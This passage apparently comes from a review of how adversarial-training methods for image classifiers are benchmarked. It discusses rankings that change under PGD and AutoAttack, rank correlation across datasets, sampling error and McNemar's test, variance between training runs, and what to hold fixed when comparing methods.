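Even a single paper can report two different accuracies for the same baseline. For N-FGSM, a one-step method that starts from unusually strong random noise, You and Lee report an AutoAttack accuracy of 45.17% in their main CIFAR-10 results and 48.98% in a comparison of radii, both with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. N-FGSM is three points worse than PGD training by the first figure and slightly better by the second. In their Tiny ImageNet results, two methods combined with the new loss have identical accuracies in all five columns, which looks like a copying error. The loss supposedly improved one of these methods by 3.8 points, far more than the other.

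### Rankings that change with the attack

The ranking of two methods can also reverse under a different attack. The researchers You and Lee tested twelve existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. The table shows six of them, with ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 models for Tiny ImageNet. "PGD" here means PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, and "AA" means AutoAttack.

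| Method | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: AA | CIFAR-100: PGD | CIFAR-100: AA | Tiny ImageNet: PGD | Tiny ImageNet: AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 52.77% | 50.16% | 29.15% | 25.06% | 21.38% | 16.33% |
| PGD training | 51.82% | 48.33% | 28.38% | 24.22% | 21.44% | 17.44% |
| FGSM-PGI | 51.75% | 48.41% | 28.23% | 24.48% | 23.07% | 17.58% |
| GAT | 53.30% | 47.96% | 27.09% | 22.87% | 16.93% | 12.62% |
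| N-FGSM | 47.36% | 45.17% | 26.25% | 23.36% | 20.52% | 16.70% |
| FGSM-RS | 44.66% | 43.34% | 18.87% | 15.93% | 19.67% | 16.39% |

On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES is 0.86 points ahead of N-FGSM under PGD and 0.37 points behind under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, GAT has the best PGD score of all twelve methods but comes fourth under AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao's results show a much larger reversal. On CIFAR-10, a one-step method called SSAT scored 51.46% under 50-step PGD, 5.2 points above PGD training without weight averaging. Under AutoAttack, SSAT scored 38.33%, 6.0 points below PGD training. You and Lee tested the same method under another name, FGSM-CKPT, and got 37.42% under PGD and 37.22% under AutoAttack. The two studies differ by 14 points under PGD but only about one under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao's heavily softened labels may have made the network harder for PGD to attack without making it more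 robust, much as penalties on logits did on MNIST.

The order of training methods depends on the dataset, even when they are ranked by accuracy under AutoAttack, as is usual. Of the twelve methods You and Lee compared, TRADES ranks first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but seventh on Tiny ImageNet. Between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, GAT falls from fourth to tenth and N-FGSM rises from eighth to fourth. The rank correlation between those two datasets is 0.59, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

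Hyperparameter settings may again explain part of this. You and Lee used the values recommended in each method's paper, and most of these papers concentrate on CIFAR-10. For TRADES, Wang and colleagues set the penalty weight to 5 on CIFAR-10, 6 on SVHN and 8 on Tiny ImageNet, so a value carried over from CIFAR-10 could put TRADES at a disadvantage on Tiny ImageNet.

Pan and Yao say that rankings in their benchmark are broadly preserved across datasets. Of the twenty methods they tested on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, sixteen move by four places or fewer under AutoAttack. But NuAT is second on CIFAR-10 and last on Tiny ImageNet, and three other methods move by nine places or more, so the rank correlation is only 0.43. Testing on CIFAR-10 alone would have made NuAT look like a good choice for Tiny ImageNet.

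### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the images a network might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, and the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way. With 1,000 images, which many papers use to save computation, the interval extends 2.8 points. If two methods are each tested on a separate random sample of 10,000 images, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

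Researchers normally test both methods on the same images, which makes a sharper comparison possible. Many images are easy for both networks or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which network is better. Suppose network A classifies 7,100 of 10,000 images correctly under attack and network B classifies 7,000:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 6,650 | 450 |
| **A wrong** | 350 | 2,550 |

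McNemar's test compares networks A and B using only the 800 images that one classifies correctly and the other does not. If the networks were equally good, each would be as likely as the other to be right on any of these images, and a split as uneven as 450 to 350 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The margin of error on the one-point lead shrinks from 1.3 points to about 0.55.

The test requires the result for every image, and papers usually publish only the totals, but these can sometimes show that a lead is doubtful. On Tiny ImageNet, N-FGSM leads TRADES by 37 images under AutoAttack. That lead would be significant at the 5% level only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 360 of the 10,000 images, which is unlikely for networks trained so differently. TRADES leads by 86 images under PGD, which would be significant with up to about 1,900 disagreements. You and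 Lee's results are therefore some evidence that TRADES is better under PGD, but very little evidence that N-FGSM is better under AutoAttack.

### Variation between training runs

A paired test can show that one trained network is better than another, but not that one training method is better, because repeating the same method gives a different network. The initial weights, the order of the images and the random starts of the attacks all change from run to run.

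Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 five times with a million generated images. AutoAttack accuracy averaged 63.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If that spread is typical of their recipe, two single runs will rarely differ by more than about 0.33 points. They say they couldn't repeat every experiment, which is understandable given how much compute these networks take to train.

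The 0.12 doesn't include sampling error, because all five networks were tested on the same images. At this accuracy, the standard error from the choice of images is 0.48 points, four times as large. A reader could wrongly conclude from "63.35 ± 0.12" that the network would score within a fraction of a point of 63.35% on new photographs. The 0.12 is also a rough estimate because it comes from only five runs, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.34.

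Other methods vary far more. These are Pan and Yao's AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49% | 0.15 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 2.19 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09% | 5.33 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 |

The last row is consistent with two runs at about 47% and one that collapsed to about 3%, much as on SVHN. ELLE's PGD results are likewise consistent with two runs at about 52% and one at about 37%, so the collapsed network would still have looked fairly robust in a test that used only PGD. Stability also depends on the dataset. NuAT's standard deviation is 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.29 on CIFAR-100.

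Averages over three runs can establish large differences between methods but not small ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a fast method called LIET averaged 19.88% and PGD training with weight averaging 19.77%. The difference is about one standard error, which is too small to support Pan and Yao's statement that LIET surpasses the other method. But LIET takes only 40% of the training time, so it is useful as a faster method even if the two are equally accurate.

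### What to hold fixed

To show that one training method beats another, a comparison has to hold everything else constant: the network, the training images (including any generated ones), the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and extras such as weight averaging. It also needs several runs of each method and an attack that isn't known to overestimate the robustness of either. Pan and Yao's benchmark comes close to meeting these conditions.

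Using the same settings for every method can still favour some of them, though. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005 was best for their standard network but made networks with certain other activation functions much worse. Those needed a value ten times smaller. Weight averaging and softened labels may also help a method less if it already does something similar, although Pan and Yao argue that they can't favour any method because every method gets them. It is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs on held-out images and to publish the settings tried.

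Researchers also have to decide what counts as equal training. Pan and Yao's benchmark runs every method for 100 epochs, which on CIFAR-10 takes 32 minutes for N-FGSM and 117 minutes for PGD training with weight averaging. If the methods had equal time instead, researchers could use N-FGSM to train a larger network or to train for more epochs, although without extra data robust overfitting might cancel the benefit of the additional epochs.

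There is a good case for comparing whole recipes instead. Anyone who needs a robust classifier wants the best combination of network, data and training, regardless of which part accounts for its robustness. The parts also interact. For example, Huang and colleagues' diffusion-model penalty helped a network trained with generated images far less than one trained without them. A controlled test on a small network without extra data could therefore lead researchers to choose a method that adds almost nothing to the best recipes, or to reject one that needs a large network to work.

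RobustBench compares recipes in this sense. According to Bunzel, it records each network's clean accuracy, AutoAttack accuracy, architecture, place and year of publication, and whether training used additional data. That is enough to choose a network, but a higher position doesn't show that the training method is better, because those fields don't include computing time, the number of runs, or the amount of tuning.
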